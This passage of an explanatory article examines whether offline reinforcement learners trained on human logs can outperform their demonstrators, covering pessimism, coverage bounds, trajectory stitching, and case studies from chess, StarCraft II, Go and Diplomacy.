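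The second row is an exception. If the best action is known to make up more than half of the log, a learner can copy the most common action, and its chance of error falls exponentially with N. With an 80% share and 100 samples, Rashidinejad and colleagues' bound on the expected loss is about 2 in 10 billion. But a learner that relies on this method can't surpass the majority, and it can fail completely if the best action makes up less than half of the log. No setting of the pessimistic learner's caution is optimal in both cases.

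"Expert" here means optimal for the task. If C* is exactly 1, the demonstrators already act optimally, so a learner cannot surpass them. A larger C* allows a larger gap between the demonstrators and the best policy. For a single decision with scores of zero or more, the average demonstrator could earn as little as 1/C* of the best possible score, but no less. With C* = 200, the demonstrators might average 0.005 where the best action earns 1. A pessimistic learner could still get within about 0.1 of the best action with roughly 20,000 samples, again leaving out constants and logarithms. So the theorems do not limit how far a learner can rise above the average demonstrator, provided that somebody took the right actions often enough.

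C* can also overstate how hard a task is, because it depends only on the worst-covered pair. *Towards Instance-Optimal Offline Reinforcement Learning with Pessimism* (Yin and Wang, 2021) replaces it with a sum over the pairs that the optimal policy visits. Each pair counts in proportion to how often the policy visits it and how unpredictable the result is, and pairs with more data count for less. A rare action late in an otherwise common route therefore adds only its own share of the error. If results are fully predictable, the shortfall shrinks as 1/N even when the data are far from expert.

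### The limit that no method can remove

The bridge example showed why we cannot determine the value of an untried action from a log. We can also calculate how much loss this makes unavoidable. Suppose we know from the data that the best recorded route scores 0.75, and nobody ever took route D. There are two possible worlds, one where D scores 1 and one where it scores 0. Both produce the same log, so any method must choose D with the same probability p in both. Compared with always taking the best route, the method loses an average of 0.25 · (1 − p) in the first world and 0.75 · p in the second.

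The larger of the two losses is lowest at p = 0.25, where both are about 0.19. Every method, cautious or not, therefore loses at least about 0.19 on average in one of the two worlds.

A few trips on D would reduce the problem without removing it. After n trips, a learner can't reliably tell whether D is slightly better or slightly worse than the alternative if the difference is around 1/√n. Any method must then lose about that much in one of the two cases. Since n is N/C* for the best action, this loss gives the √(C*/N) limit.

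Gabbianelli, Papini and Neu (2022), in *Online Learning with Off-Policy Feedback*, meet the same obstacle in a setting where the learner acts in every round but sees only the reward of another policy's action. An adversary sets the rewards and can hide the best ones among the actions that the other policy rarely takes. The researchers therefore don't try to match the best policy in every case. Their bound on the total loss over n rounds with K actions is √(2Cn · ln K), where C measures how well the observed policy covers the comparison policy. They get this bound by making the reward estimates slightly low.

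The optimal policy can be learned from a log that meets a fairly modest requirement. According to Yin and Wang, arguably the weakest sufficient condition is that the behavior policy gives some probability to every state-action pair that one optimal policy visits. Steier writes that consistent improvement is impossible without further assumptions if C* is infinite. This applies only to reaching the policy for which C* is infinite, since the learner can still beat the demonstrators by matching another policy that the log covers.

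### How features extend coverage

One such assumption is that untried actions share features with familiar ones. Suppose travel time depends only on the kilometers of highway and of city street, each with its own average speed. Half of the logged trips take a road with 10 km of highway, and half take one with 10 km of street. Nobody has taken a third road, which has 10 km of each, but its expected time is the sum of the other two roads' expected times.

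Jiang and Xie give a formula for coverage of this kind. If φ lists the features and Σ is the average of φφᵀ over the log, the coverage coefficient for a policy is at most

E[φ]ᵀ Σ⁻¹ E[φ],

where E[φ] is the policy's average feature list. In units of 10 km, the third road has φ = (1, 1), and Σ has ½ in each diagonal entry and zeros elsewhere, so the coefficient is 2 + 2 = 4. The learner can estimate the third road's time about as well as if that road made up a quarter of the log. Counting trips would give it an infinite coefficient.

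Because only the average features matter, a learner can sometimes evaluate a policy without being able to evaluate its parts. If every logged trip used the third road, the learner could work out the average time of a driver who alternates between 20 km of pure highway and 20 km of pure street, but not which of the two is faster. If a route includes a bridge, and bridges have their own speed that isn't in the log, the coefficient is infinite again.

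For tasks with many steps, Jin and colleagues prove that if the log covers the feature directions along the optimal policy's path, the shortfall falls with the square root of the number of recorded trips. This assumes that both rewards and transitions are linear in known features. More general results usually rest on two conditions:

- *Realizability*: the set of functions that the learner can represent contains the true Q-function.
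- *Bellman completeness*: if we take any function in the set and compute the reward plus the value it gives to the next state, the result is also in the set.

Realizability alone is often not enough. Jiang and Xie cite an example in which a standard algorithm diverges with infinite data and perfect optimization, even though the true Q-function lies in a linear class with a single adjustable number. Completeness is awkward to meet because enlarging the set of candidate functions can break it. The pessimistic method that rates each policy by its lowest plausible value needs completeness only for the comparison policy, and realizability for the other policies.

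Features avoid the two-world argument by ruling out one of the worlds. If travel time is linear in the features, only one time for the third road fits the log. But the log can't be used to check whether the formula holds on roads nobody took, so a learner with the wrong features may give wrong estimates with high confidence. For this reason, Steier warns against applying the linear guarantees to arbitrary features from a deep network. Features can therefore let a policy go beyond what people did, but the guarantee then depends on an assumption about the world as well as on the data.

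### Is pessimism the best rule?

Jin and colleagues call their policy the "best effort" that a dataset allows. They support this with a lower bound on the ratio of a learner's shortfall to the uncertainty along the optimal policy's path. For every algorithm, there is some problem and dataset where this ratio is at least a fixed constant. Their own algorithm matches that bound, apart from factors that depend on the number of features and steps.

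Buckman and colleagues reach a similar view from a bound with two parts. The first is small if at least one good policy has low uncertainty, and the second is small only if every policy does. As they increase pessimism from none to full, the second part shrinks to zero and the uncertainty in the first part doubles, so they expect an intermediate level to work best. Too much pessimism can hurt performance. In one of their tests, on a simplified version of the Atari game Freeway, their pessimistic neural network barely improved on imitation, while a learner without pessimism did almost perfectly on some of the datasets.

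Xiao and colleagues dispute that pessimism is optimal in any general sense. They study a single decision in which the log contains action i exactly nᵢ times, and they score each action by

average reward + α / √nᵢ.

A negative α makes the rule pessimistic, zero makes it greedy, and a positive α makes it optimistic. All three kinds of rule provably have the same worst-case loss, up to a logarithmic factor, as long as α isn't too large in either direction. That loss is about 1/√n, where n is the number of times the least-tried action was tried, and no method can avoid it. Every rule has a bad case because an adversary can always make the least-tried action slightly better or slightly worse than the rest.

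They then show that no single rule comes close to the best result achievable on each problem separately. With two actions, a rule that favors the first makes very few mistakes when the first is better, and a rule that favors the second makes very few when the second is better. No single rule can match both, and the ratio by which it falls behind grows without limit as the log grows. Yin and Wang do prove a lower bound for individual problems, which their pessimistic algorithm nearly matches. But it is a local minimax bound, which requires a method to do well on the given problem and on similar ones, so a rule that just happens to favor the right action doesn't count as better.

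These results conflict less than they seem to. Xiao and colleagues allow the best action to be the one with the least data. Rashidinejad and colleagues limit C*, so the best action must have a reasonable share of the log. Under that condition, they show that for any log of at least 500 samples there are problems with C* no higher than 1.1 in which greedily picking the action with the highest average loses almost 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. Jin and colleagues get a similar effect by measuring losses against the uncertainty about the optimal policy. Xiao and colleagues also prove that when each loss is divided by the difficulty of estimating the best action's value, pessimism is nearly optimal, while greedy and optimistic rules are not. Pessimism is therefore the best rule if we mainly care about doing well when people often took the best action.

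Another argument for pessimism doesn't depend on choosing such a yardstick. Suppose people tried some actions many times and the others hardly at all. Pessimism does well if at least one good action is among the well-tested ones. Optimism does better only if people tested all the bad actions and neglected all the good ones. Xiao and colleagues compare loss bounds for the two rules when the well-tested actions are a random subset. With ten actions, five of them well tested, pessimism has the better bound in at least 99.6% of cases. With two actions, it is guaranteed the better bound in only half of cases. In simulations that compared actual losses, pessimism also had the lower loss more often as the number of actions grew.

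Human demonstrators don't choose actions at random, which can favor either pessimism or optimism in this comparison. Pessimism does even better than in these figures if people mostly try sensible actions. If a whole profession has overlooked the best option, a pessimistic method will miss it too, but an optimistic one would find it only by luck when there are thousands of other untried options, most of them bad.

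Gabbianelli and colleagues take the results of Xiao and colleagues as a sign that "pessimism may not necessarily play a special role in offline optimization", but they leave the question open. Their own algorithm is pessimistic, and they found that it works well for guarantees that depend on how well the data cover the comparison policy. The bound for the standard method, without their adjustment, depends on the least-covered action.

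### Guaranteed return or least regret?

The disagreement is partly about what a learner should aim for. A learner that maximizes *guaranteed return* picks the policy whose worst result across the plausible worlds is highest. One that minimizes *regret* tries to keep the gap small between its result and the best possible result in whichever world turns out to be real.

In the example with route D, these goals lead to different policies.

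| Rule | Chance of taking D | Lowest expected score | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximize guaranteed return | 0% | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Minimize largest regret | 25% | 0.56 | 0.19 |
| Take the most optimistic option | 100% | 0 | 0.75 |

The first learner never takes D. The second takes it on a quarter of its trips, despite having no evidence about it, because missing a perfect route also counts as a loss. Jiang and Xie give a similar example with two uncertain actions that have the same worst-case regret. Choosing between them at random halves that regret, while a learner that maximizes the guaranteed return always takes the one with the higher lower bound.

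The difference grows as the demonstrators get worse. The learner that minimizes regret takes D 80% of the time if the best recorded route scores only 0.2, but only 5% of the time if that route scores 0.95. The learner that maximizes guaranteed return stays on the recorded route in both cases. A pessimistic policy therefore stays within human experience partly because of the goal it is given. Minimizing regret on the same data would lead it outside that experience more often, but with a lower guaranteed score.

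## How can a learner confined to human data outperform the people who made it?

A learner that only takes actions found in the human data can still outperform the people who produced it. It can average out their mistakes, imitate a different person in each kind of situation, combine the good parts of separate attempts, or use the reward to identify which recorded actions are good enough. Averaging and choosing whom to imitate don't require a reward, so a learner that only imitates can also benefit from them.

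### Averaging out mistakes

Suppose two chess players face the same position, and each finds the best move 45% of the time. The other 55% of the time, one plays a bad knight move and the other plays a bad pawn move. A model that imitates both players equally plays the best move 45% of the time and each bad move 27.5% of the time. The best move is now the most common, so the model would outperform both players in this position if it always played its most likely move.

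Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) prove in *Transcendence* that imitation isn't enough to outperform the best demonstrator without lowering the model's *temperature*, a setting that controls how strongly it favors its likeliest options. At a temperature of 1, the model samples moves in the proportions it learned. If all the demonstrators face the same situations equally often, an exact imitator's expected score at this setting is the average of theirs, which can't be higher than the best one. Near 0, the model almost always picks the likeliest move, which amounts to a majority vote.

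The researchers tested this with transformers, the type of network behind language models. They took about a billion human games from the chess site Lichess and trained three models of 50 million parameters, each only on games by players rated up to a set limit (1000, 1300 or 1500). The models learned to predict the next character in a game's written record. They were given no board or list of rules, and the training didn't reward winning, although the records included results. Each model then played 300 games against three levels of the chess program Stockfish, and lost a game if it failed five times in a row to produce a legal move.

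At a temperature of 0.001, the models capped at 1000 and 1300 both reached a rating of about 1500, higher than any player in their data. They did not exceed their caps when they sampled moves in the proportions they had learned. Most of the gain came from a small number of positions. By Stockfish's estimate, the lower temperature raised the 1000 model's average chance of winning only slightly, from 37.8% to 40.0%, but in some positions it added more than five percentage points.

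The model capped at 1500 did not surpass its players at any temperature. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a 1000-rated player resembles a 1500-rated player who makes random errors, but that a 1500-rated player isn't just a 2000-rated player who makes random errors. In positions that came up more than 100 times, the recorded moves were less varied in the data with higher caps, which fits this explanation. That measure leaves out most of the middle of the game, where nearly every position is unique, and three models are too few to establish the cause.

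Maia, an earlier chess program, showed a similar effect. Each version was trained to predict the moves of players at a particular rating, and each plays above that rating. Lichess' *Introducing Maia, a human-like neural network chess engine* compares the 1100 version to "a committee of 1100-rated players" whose individual errors tend to average out.

A KL penalty does relatively little to prevent this kind of improvement. Always taking an action that makes up a share p of the data gives a KL divergence of ln(1/p) nats, so the penalty is smallest for the most common action. In the two-player example, the divergence is 0.8 nats. But a majority vote also repeats common mistakes every time. In the earlier log of routes A, B and C, 90% of drivers took the worst route. Always taking it would score 0.60, slightly below the 0.62 from copying the drivers' proportions.

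### Following the right person

People who share a misconception will outvote those who know better, unless the latter supply most of the data on that subject. Suppose a lawyer answers 90% of legal questions correctly but only 30% of questions about cryptography, and a cryptographer does the reverse. Each scores 60% on a test split equally between the two subjects. If each writes 90% of the text on their own subject, a model that imitates the text scores 0.9 · 0.9 + 0.1 · 0.3 = 84%, which beats both of them even at a temperature of 1. The proof by Zhang and colleagues doesn't rule this out, because the two experts no longer face the same questions equally often. If they wrote equal amounts on both subjects, the model would score 60% too.

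In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) call this *skill selection* and the averaging of errors *skill denoising*. They show that, with two experts, selection works only if the expert who is better on a question is, on average, more likely to have written about it.

They tested both effects by training GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, on simulated experts' statements about fictional people and places. In the denoising test, each of 100 experts knew 20% of the facts and made random errors about the rest, but the model answered more than 80% of questions correctly. In the selection test, each expert knew 1% or 10% of the facts. With enough experts who wrote mainly about what they knew, the model's accuracy was close to perfect.

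### Joining good parts of different records

In the earlier commuting example, Ann takes 20 minutes to reach the shared junction and 40 after it, while Ben takes 45 and then 20, so each is slower than the other on one part of the trip.

A learner that works backward starts at the junction. Ann's road from there is worth −40 and Ben's is worth −20, so the junction is worth −20 to a driver who chooses well. The learner then adds this value to the time each driver took to get there:

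- Ann's first half: −20 + (−20) = −40
- Ben's first half: −45 + (−20) = −65

Ben's fast finish raises the value of Ann's fast start, so the learner starts like Ann, finishes like Ben and arrives in 40 minutes. Researchers call this *trajectory stitching*.

Pessimism does not prevent this if the log covers both halves well. Suppose the penalty is 100/√n minutes for a road with n recorded trips, and the log contains 10,000 trips on each road. The penalty then adds one minute to each half, so the choice stays the same. The learner would switch to Ann's slow finish only if the log had 22 or fewer trips on Ben's. A KL penalty of five minutes per nat also does little harm. If the two drivers contributed equally to the log, the penalized policy takes the better road at least 98% of the time in each half and averages about 40.5 minutes.

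The result can be very unlike anything a person would do. Suppose a trip has 20 stages, all drivers pass through the same junctions, and a third of them take the best road at each stage. If their choices are independent, only about one driver in 3.5 billion takes the best road every time. But each of those roads makes up a third of the logged choices at its stage, so the concentrability coefficient C* is only 3. The theorems in the previous section depend on how common each step is, not on how common the whole trip is.

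Methods that imitate whole trajectories are worse at stitching. The best known, Decision Transformer, learns which actions were taken when a given amount of reward was still to come, and at test time the user asks for a high total. Suppose the user asks for a 60-minute trip, the best in the log. The model drives Ann's first half in 20 minutes, which leaves 40. The recorded trips with 40 minutes left at the junction are Ann's, with their slow second halves. If the user asks for 40 minutes instead, no recorded trip matches the request at the start. *DaCe-DT* (2026) describes this difficulty with a similar pair of trajectories, one that succeeds early and fails later and one that does the opposite. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls stitching the method's central limitation but adds that this doesn't make Decision Transformer weak in general.

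Stitching is harder with real human data because two people almost never reach exactly the same state. Ren, Hou and Song (2026), in *NEEDLEWORK*, give the example of two demonstrations of folding laundry with a two-armed robot, one with well-folded sleeves and one with a well-folded bottom. Their method generates short sequences of actions that connect a moment in one recording to a moment in another. A second network checks whether the actions would get there, and a policy then learns by imitation from the original recordings and the accepted connections. On a real robot, the method's success rate was 24 percentage points higher than the strongest alternative's for folding sweaters and 18 points higher for racking dishes, with 50 trials per task. These results compare the method with other algorithms, so they don't show whether the robot did better than its demonstrators.

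Language models can similarly combine facts from different experts. If one expert knows where a person works and another knows which city that employer is in, a model trained on both might work out the city where the person works. Abreu and colleagues call this *skill generalization*. They tested a billion-parameter model on questions that no single simulated expert could answer. It got 34% right, compared with 20% for guessing from simple statistics, and over 60% when it wrote down the intermediate fact first.

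### Using reward where many actions would do

A robot reaching for a cup can approach from many directions, but it has to close its fingers in just the right way. Kumar, Hong and colleagues (2022), in *When Should We Prefer Offline Reinforcement Learning Over Behavioral Cloning?*, call states that require such precision *critical states*. In a non-critical state, many actions are nearly as good as the best one, and the others are clearly worse.

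Suppose a task takes 20 steps, only one of them in a critical state. The demonstrator makes a mistake on 2% of steps, and any mistake ruins the attempt. An exact imitator succeeds with probability 0.98²⁰, or about 67%. A learner that uses reward to avoid the mistakes in the 19 easy states, and only matches the demonstrator in the critical one, succeeds 98% of the time.

Easy states are also easy to learn from rewards. If eight actions are good enough, a cautious learner has to find only one of them. If each independently has a 30% chance of looking bad because of noise, all eight look bad with probability 0.3⁸, less than one in 10,000. An imitator doesn't benefit from having several good actions available.

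Kumar and colleagues wanted to know when this kind of advantage outweighs the noise in value estimates. Earlier experiments had given mixed answers, and several had found that cloning did better. The researchers assumed that an attempt earns at most 1 in total, as in tasks that either succeed or fail. With S states, N samples and a horizon H = 1/(1 − γ), roughly the number of steps that matter, their bounds on the shortfall from the optimal policy are, without constants and logarithms:

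- Cloning: (C* − 1) · H/2 + S · H/N
- Conservative learning: √(C* · S · H/N) + C* · S · H/N

The first term in the bound for cloning does not depend on N, because more data only makes the copy more exact. With 100 states, a horizon of 100 and a million samples, cloning has the better bound on perfect expert data, 0.01 against 0.11. If C* rises to 1.01, the bound for cloning grows to 0.51, while the other method's bound stays at about 0.11. These figures leave out constants, so they are only a guide to how the two methods scale.

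When C* is exactly 1, no method can improve on a worst-case loss of about S · H/N, which comes from states missing from the log. But Kumar and colleagues point out that even expert data often have a C* above 1. People make occasional mistakes, and a deployed robot may start from different positions than it did in the demonstrations.

They also prove that an offline learner can match or beat cloning on near-expert data if no policy spends more than a fraction 1/H of its time in critical states, or about one step per attempt. The proof assumes that the log contains every action in every state several times, which is rare in expert data. They expect the result to hold more widely.

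Another of their results suggests that a learner can do better with data that contain mistakes. Noisy recordings show what happens after a wrong move, so a learner with rewards can find out which moves to avoid. Expert recordings don't show this, so a cloned policy that drifts off course has nothing to copy. If the noisy data cover the optimal policy well enough, the conservative learner's bound grows with √H, where H is the length of the task, while cloning's bound on the same amount of expert data grows with H. Making the task 100 times longer then multiplies the first bound by 10 and the second by 100.

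A simpler way to use reward is to estimate how well each action turns out when people carry on as usual, then improve the policy once using those estimates. This can miss good actions that people usually follow with bad ones. Suppose one road leads quickly to a fork where 10% of drivers finish in 10 minutes and the rest take 60, while another road always takes 40. The first road averages 55 minutes, so after one round of improvement the learner picks the second. With another round, the learner takes account of its own better choice at the fork and picks the first road. Kumar and colleagues prove that several rounds can beat a single one by a wide margin when the demonstrators were far from optimal.

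### The 2022 experiments

Kumar and colleagues compared cloning with conservative Q-learning (CQL) on simulated tasks. The table gives success rates in percent, averaged over three training runs. The first three result columns are for expert data, and the last is for the same amount of data from a deliberately noisy script.

| Task | Expert | Cloning | CQL, untuned | CQL, tuned | CQL, noisy data |
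|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium ant maze | Script | 53.2 | 20.8 | 55.9 | |
| Medium ant maze, varied starts | Script | 55.2 | 19.0 | 67.0 | |
| Large ant maze | Script | 4.8 | 0 | 0 | |
| Large ant maze, varied starts | Script | 1.3 | 0 | 5.1 | |
| Open a drawer, grasp an object | Script | 33.2 | 22.8 | 51.9 | 92.4 |
| Same, after closing another drawer | Script | 17.4 | 20.0 | 49.7 | 90.3 |
| Same, after moving an obstacle | Script | 14.5 | 12.3 | 23.5 | 85.7 |
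| Hammer a nail | People | 71.0 | 62.5 | 78.1 | |
| Open a door | People | 86.3 | 70.3 | 79.1 | |
| Twirl a pen | People | 73.0 | 64.0 | 74.1 | |
| Pick up and move a ball | People | 0 | 0 | 0 | |

The largest gains came from the noisy data. Each drawer-task dataset had 5,000 attempts. All the expert attempts succeeded, yet a policy cloned from them completed the hardest task only 14.5% of the time. The noisy script handled the drawers correctly only 40% to 50% of the time, but CQL trained on its attempts reached 85.7%. This is the study's clearest case of a pessimistic learner surpassing the source of its data.

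The results on human data were much less clear. The last four tasks used recordings of people to train policies for a simulated hand with 24 joints. Tuned CQL scored higher than cloning on the hammer task, lower on the door task and about the same on the pen task, but the differences were no larger than the variation between training runs. In the remaining task, neither method ever moved the ball. The study doesn't compare the policies with the people themselves, so it doesn't show that CQL surpassed human demonstrators.

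On expert data, the comparison depended largely on tuning. With its default settings, CQL did worse than cloning, which ignores the reward, on nine of the eleven tasks. After tuning, CQL did better on eight, even though the researchers gave cloning an advantage by reporting its best version in actual tests. They tuned CQL without new trials, by watching how its Q-values changed during training. On the hand tasks, where the values kept falling, they randomly switched off parts of the network during training to reduce overfitting, and chose a version from soon after the values peaked. In the ant mazes, where the values leveled off, they used a method that lets the network fit the data more closely.

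The expert data for seven Atari games came from the end of a program's training, and the noisy data were half expert play and half early, mostly random play. In five games, CQL trained on the noisy data beat both cloning trained on the expert data and a single round of policy improvement on the same noisy data. It did worse than cloning in Pong and Q*bert.

Later work on scheduling found a stronger version of the effect. In *Generalizing Beyond Suboptimality*, van Remmerden, Bukhsh and Zhang (2025) trained a conservative learner to assign factory jobs to machines so that all the work finishes as early as possible. Data from random schedules produced better policies than data from stronger methods, because random schedules try more of the options in each state. They attribute this to the immediate feedback on how much each assignment delays the finish, and to every schedule having the same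 number of steps, so random behavior never ends an attempt early. In many robot tasks, by contrast, the only reward comes at the end, and a robot that moves at random rarely earns it.

### Good actions that nobody took

All of these methods need someone to have taken the good action at least occasionally, so none of them could identify the bridge in the commuters' example as the fastest way across the city.

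Neural networks make the boundary less sharp. Most chess positions after the opening are new, so the chess models had to choose moves in positions that no player in their data had faced. The robot connections in *NEEDLEWORK* are also new sequences of actions, but they are short and resemble recorded movements. *An AI Which Imitates Humans Can Beat Humans* (Cunningham, 2023) suggests that a model with different prior assumptions from ours could find patterns in human observations that people had missed, such as cycles in astronomical records. At the time, Cunningham found little evidence that imitation had produced superhuman performance.

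The chess and language studies don't provide evidence of that kind of discovery either. Zhang and colleagues write that removing errors is not evidence that a model can devise solutions that a human expert could not. Abreu and colleagues say their taxonomy leaves out "skill discovery", in which a model acquires an ability that none of its sources had.

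## What happened when learners were trained on human games and robot demonstrations?

Most of the offline learners described so far trained on data generated by programs. Human records are harder to learn from, because people rely on memory, differ in skill and leave most options untried. Games are useful for measuring how well a program learns from such records, since official ratings can show where it would rank among its demonstrators.

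### StarCraft without new games

StarCraft II is a video game in which two players gather resources, build armies and fight in real time on a map they can only partly see. Its publisher, Blizzard, has released millions of recorded games, and Mathieu, Ozair and colleagues (2023) turned them into a test of offline learning in *AlphaStar Unplugged*. They kept about 1.4 million games by players in the top 22% of the official rankings. Each game counts once from each player's side, which gives 2.8 million episodes and over 30 years of play. The learners could play test games to help the researchers choose settings, but they could not train on those games. The only reward was the final result.

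At each step, a player chooses a command, the units to carry it out, a target and when to act next. This gives about 10^26 possible actions, compared with 18 in an Atari game, so even a log this large contains only a tiny fraction of them.

The researchers first trained a network to imitate the players, giving it each player's rating so that at test time they could have it play like a top-rated player. This network won 84% of its games against a strong built-in opponent. Further training on 21,836 winning episodes by players rated above 6,200 raised this to 89%. A network trained from the start on only a similar set of wins by top players won just 51%, because there were too few games to learn from.

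Methods that estimate a Q-value for each action did no better than the clone. Plain Q-learning lost every game against the built-in opponent. Four other methods were more cautious and won 83% or 84% of their games. One of them, batch-constrained Q-learning (BCQ), chooses only among actions that resemble recorded ones.

A single step of improvement worked much better. The researchers estimated how likely the recorded players were to win from each position and kept this estimate fixed. For two agents, they then trained a policy to favor moves that led to better positions than expected. A third agent kept the cloned policy and used the estimate to search ahead during play. These agents won 90% to 93% of their games against a clone built like the one in AlphaStar, DeepMind's earlier StarCraft project.

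The table gives their Elo ratings, a scale on which a lead of 400 points means winning about ten games in eleven.

| Agent | Elo |
|---|---|
| AlphaStar Final, trained by playing new games | 2968 |
| Best offline agent | 1578 |
| Earlier AlphaStar clones, one per race, refined on elite wins | 1545 |
| New clone, refined on elite wins | 1485 |
| New clone | 1380 |
| Earlier AlphaStar clone, all races | 1171 |
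| Built-in opponent | 1000 |

(A "race" is one of the three sides a player can choose, each with its own units.)

Mathieu and colleagues didn't test their agents against people, but we can roughly estimate how the agents would rank from the earlier project. In *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues entered their refined clones in the official online rankings, where the clones' average rating was 3,699, above 84% of human players. The best offline agent is 33 Elo points stronger than these clones, which means winning about 55% of games against them, so it would probably rate slightly above 3,700.

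That is near the bottom of the range of its demonstrators, who were all rated above 3,500. If 22% of players are above 3,500 and 16% are above 3,699, about three-quarters of the people eligible for the dataset were better than the refined clones. The best offline agent clearly surpassed its own clone but probably did not reach the level of the average demonstrator. This estimate is based on games between programs, and ratings from those games may not match ratings against people exactly.

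Poor value estimates seem to explain most of the shortfall. Replacing the fixed estimate with one that followed the changing policy improved the agent at first, but it then got worse as it moved away from recorded play. Using search during training made the policy collapse onto a few actions with inflated values. Limited data contributes to these errors, and so does the reward, which is the same for beating a weak player as for beating a professional.

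Caution was probably not the main limit, because the agents did worse when they had more freedom to depart from the data. But it still limited what they could improve. They improved only which command they chose and when, and copied people in the other parts of each action. They also stopped after one step of improvement.

### What changed when AlphaStar could play

AlphaStar Final started from cloned human play and then trained for 44 days against a large group of other agents. It reached ratings of 5,835 to 6,275, depending on the race, which DeepMind (2019) reported was above 99.8% of active players. It was therefore far better than the average demonstrator, but probably not better than the best, since the scale goes up to about 7,000.

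Training also included a KL penalty throughout for departing from the cloned human policy. In a simplified test by Vinyals and colleagues, an agent that started from human play but had no such penalty reached an Elo of 1,020. Adding the penalty raised this to 1,400. Good strategies in StarCraft take thousands of coordinated steps, and an agent would almost never find them by random variation. The penalty kept the agent trying the kinds of play that people use.

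A learner penalized for leaving human play can therefore still perform well above most humans when it can gather new data. However, the performance gap between AlphaStar Final and the offline agents doesn't measure the value of new data alone, because AlphaStar Final also used several orders of magnitude more computing power.

### Search anchored to human moves in chess and Go

In chess and Go, a program can get new information by searching ahead, because the rules determine the position each move leads to. In *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021) tested whether such search could make a program trained to imitate human players stronger without making it less human-like.

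The experiments used three versions of Maia, a chess program that imitates players at a chosen rating, and a Go model trained on about 73,000 professional games. Clones of strong players are often weaker than the players they imitate. The Maia version trained on players rated 1900 to 1999 is rated hundreds of points below them, except in very fast games. A likely reason is that strong players calculate several moves ahead, while the clone chooses its move without any search. A shortage of data can hardly be the reason, since each version learned from about ten million games.

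The researchers added Monte Carlo tree search, which explores possible continuations and searches the promising ones more. The search favors moves to which the clone assigns a high probability of human play, and one setting controls how strongly. This is approximately equivalent to a KL penalty that keeps the search close to the clone. The table shows how often each program's first choice matched the move the person played.

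| Players to predict | Clone alone | Clone with search, best setting | Clone with search, weakest anchor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess, rated about 1100 | 51.1% | 51.3% | 47.4% |
| Chess, rated about 1500 | 52.4% | 52.9% | 50.1% |
| Chess, rated about 1900 | 53.2% | 54.3% | 52.4% |
| Go professionals | 57.8% | 58.5% | 57.1% |

The improvements are small but well outside the margin of error of about 0.1 points. In chess, the improvements grow with the players' rating, as we would expect if better players plan further ahead. If the anchor is too weak, the search picks moves that people don't play, and its predictions become worse than the clone's.

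The search also made the programs much stronger. With some settings, they won more than 90% of their games against the clone without search and still predicted human moves better than it did. A 90% win rate corresponds to about 380 Elo points, which could close much of the gap between the strongest Maia version and its players. But Jacob and colleagues didn't test the programs against people, so we only know that they surpassed their clones.

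These programs use the exact rules of the game, so they are not purely offline learners. But they show that a program kept close to human play can still have plenty of room to improve, and that copying human moves while also planning ahead can produce more human-like play than copying alone.

### Playing Diplomacy with people

Diplomacy is a board game in which seven players compete for 34 supply centers on a map of Europe. Everyone reveals their orders at the same time. Units can support the moves of other units, including those belonging to other players, and it is very hard to win without cooperation. In the "no-press" version, players can't talk, so they have to show their intentions through their moves. A player's score is the square of their number of centers divided by the sum of all seven players' squares, and an even share is 1/7, or about 14.3%.

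For this game, Jacob and colleagues developed a search method called piKL. It simulates the current turn many times, and each simulated player learns which orders do well against the others. Each player maximizes

expected score − λ · D(π ‖ τ),

where π is the player's policy, τ is a clone of human players and λ is the strength of the anchor. With λ = 0.1, always choosing an order that people choose once in 1,000 times costs 0.69, which is more than two-thirds of the highest possible score. With λ = 0.0001, it costs only 0.0007.

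At λ = 0.1, the agent predicted human orders about as well as the clone and scored 1.4 times as much as the clone did. At λ = 0.001, it scored about 5% higher than search without an anchor and predicted human orders better. A mild anchor therefore made the agent stronger, even though it seems only to restrict what the agent can do.

*Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2022) extended this method with *DiL-piKL*, which draws λ at random from a range for each simulated player because some people play more conventionally than others. For most of the game, the range is 0.0001 to 0.1. The agent therefore expects others to play like people, but it chooses its own orders with λ = 0.0001, which leaves it almost free to pick the best reply. On the first turn it raises its own λ to 0.01, which makes its openings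 more varied and human-like.

They also used the method to train two agents, Diplodocus-Low and Diplodocus-High, through self-play, in which a program plays against copies of itself. For both agents, half of the simulated player types had λ = 0.1 during training. The other half had λ = 0.0001 for Diplodocus-Low and 0.01 for Diplodocus-High.

The researchers tested these two agents and two others in a tournament of 200 games with 62 people, from beginners to experts. Each game had six humans and one program, and nobody knew which player was the program. The ranks below cover the 43 participants, humans and programs, who played at least five games.

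| Participant | Training | Average score | Rank by Elo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | Self-play with a stronger anchor | 27% ± 4% | 1 |
| Highest-ranked human | | 25% ± 6% | 2 |
| Diplodocus-Low | Self-play with a weaker anchor | 26% ± 4% | 3 |
| BRBot | Best replies to a human clone | 23% ± 4% | 6 |
| DORA | Self-play without human data | 13% ± 3% | 32 |

Both Diplodocus agents were clearly better than the average human in the tournament, but the error margins of one standard error are too wide to show that the agents were better than the best human. Three expert players reviewed the games without knowing which program was which. Each chose a Diplodocus agent as the strongest program and a Diplodocus agent as the one they would most like to work with.

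The participants may not have been the people whose games trained the clone, so this is only an approximate comparison with the demonstrators. The two versions did about equally well, both against people and in a separate test against other programs, so nothing in the results suggests that the anchor limited the agents' performance.

### Why an anchor helps with human partners

DORA did poorly even though it had already reached superhuman performance in a two-player version of Diplomacy. In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, a program can use self-play to find a strategy that does not lose on average against any opponent. But a game that rewards cooperation can have many good strategies, each of which works only if every player follows it.

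Suppose two drivers meet on a narrow road. Each scores 1 if both keep right or both keep left, and 0 otherwise. Human drivers keep right 95% of the time. A program that trains against copies of itself may settle on keeping left, which scores 1 in training but averages 0.05 with human drivers. More of this training won't help, because the program already has a perfect score in it.

A strong enough anchor to human behavior solves this problem. With λ = 0.5, copies that start out keeping left switch and end up keeping right more than 99% of the time. With λ = 0.1, they stay on the left, because a copy that switched alone would lose one point and reduce its penalty by only about 0.3.

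Starting from a clone of human play also helps, but it may not be enough. The agent DNVI started from human data, then trained without an anchor and drifted away from human play. It scored 15% against the mixed group of programs, while the Diplodocus agents scored 28% and 29%.

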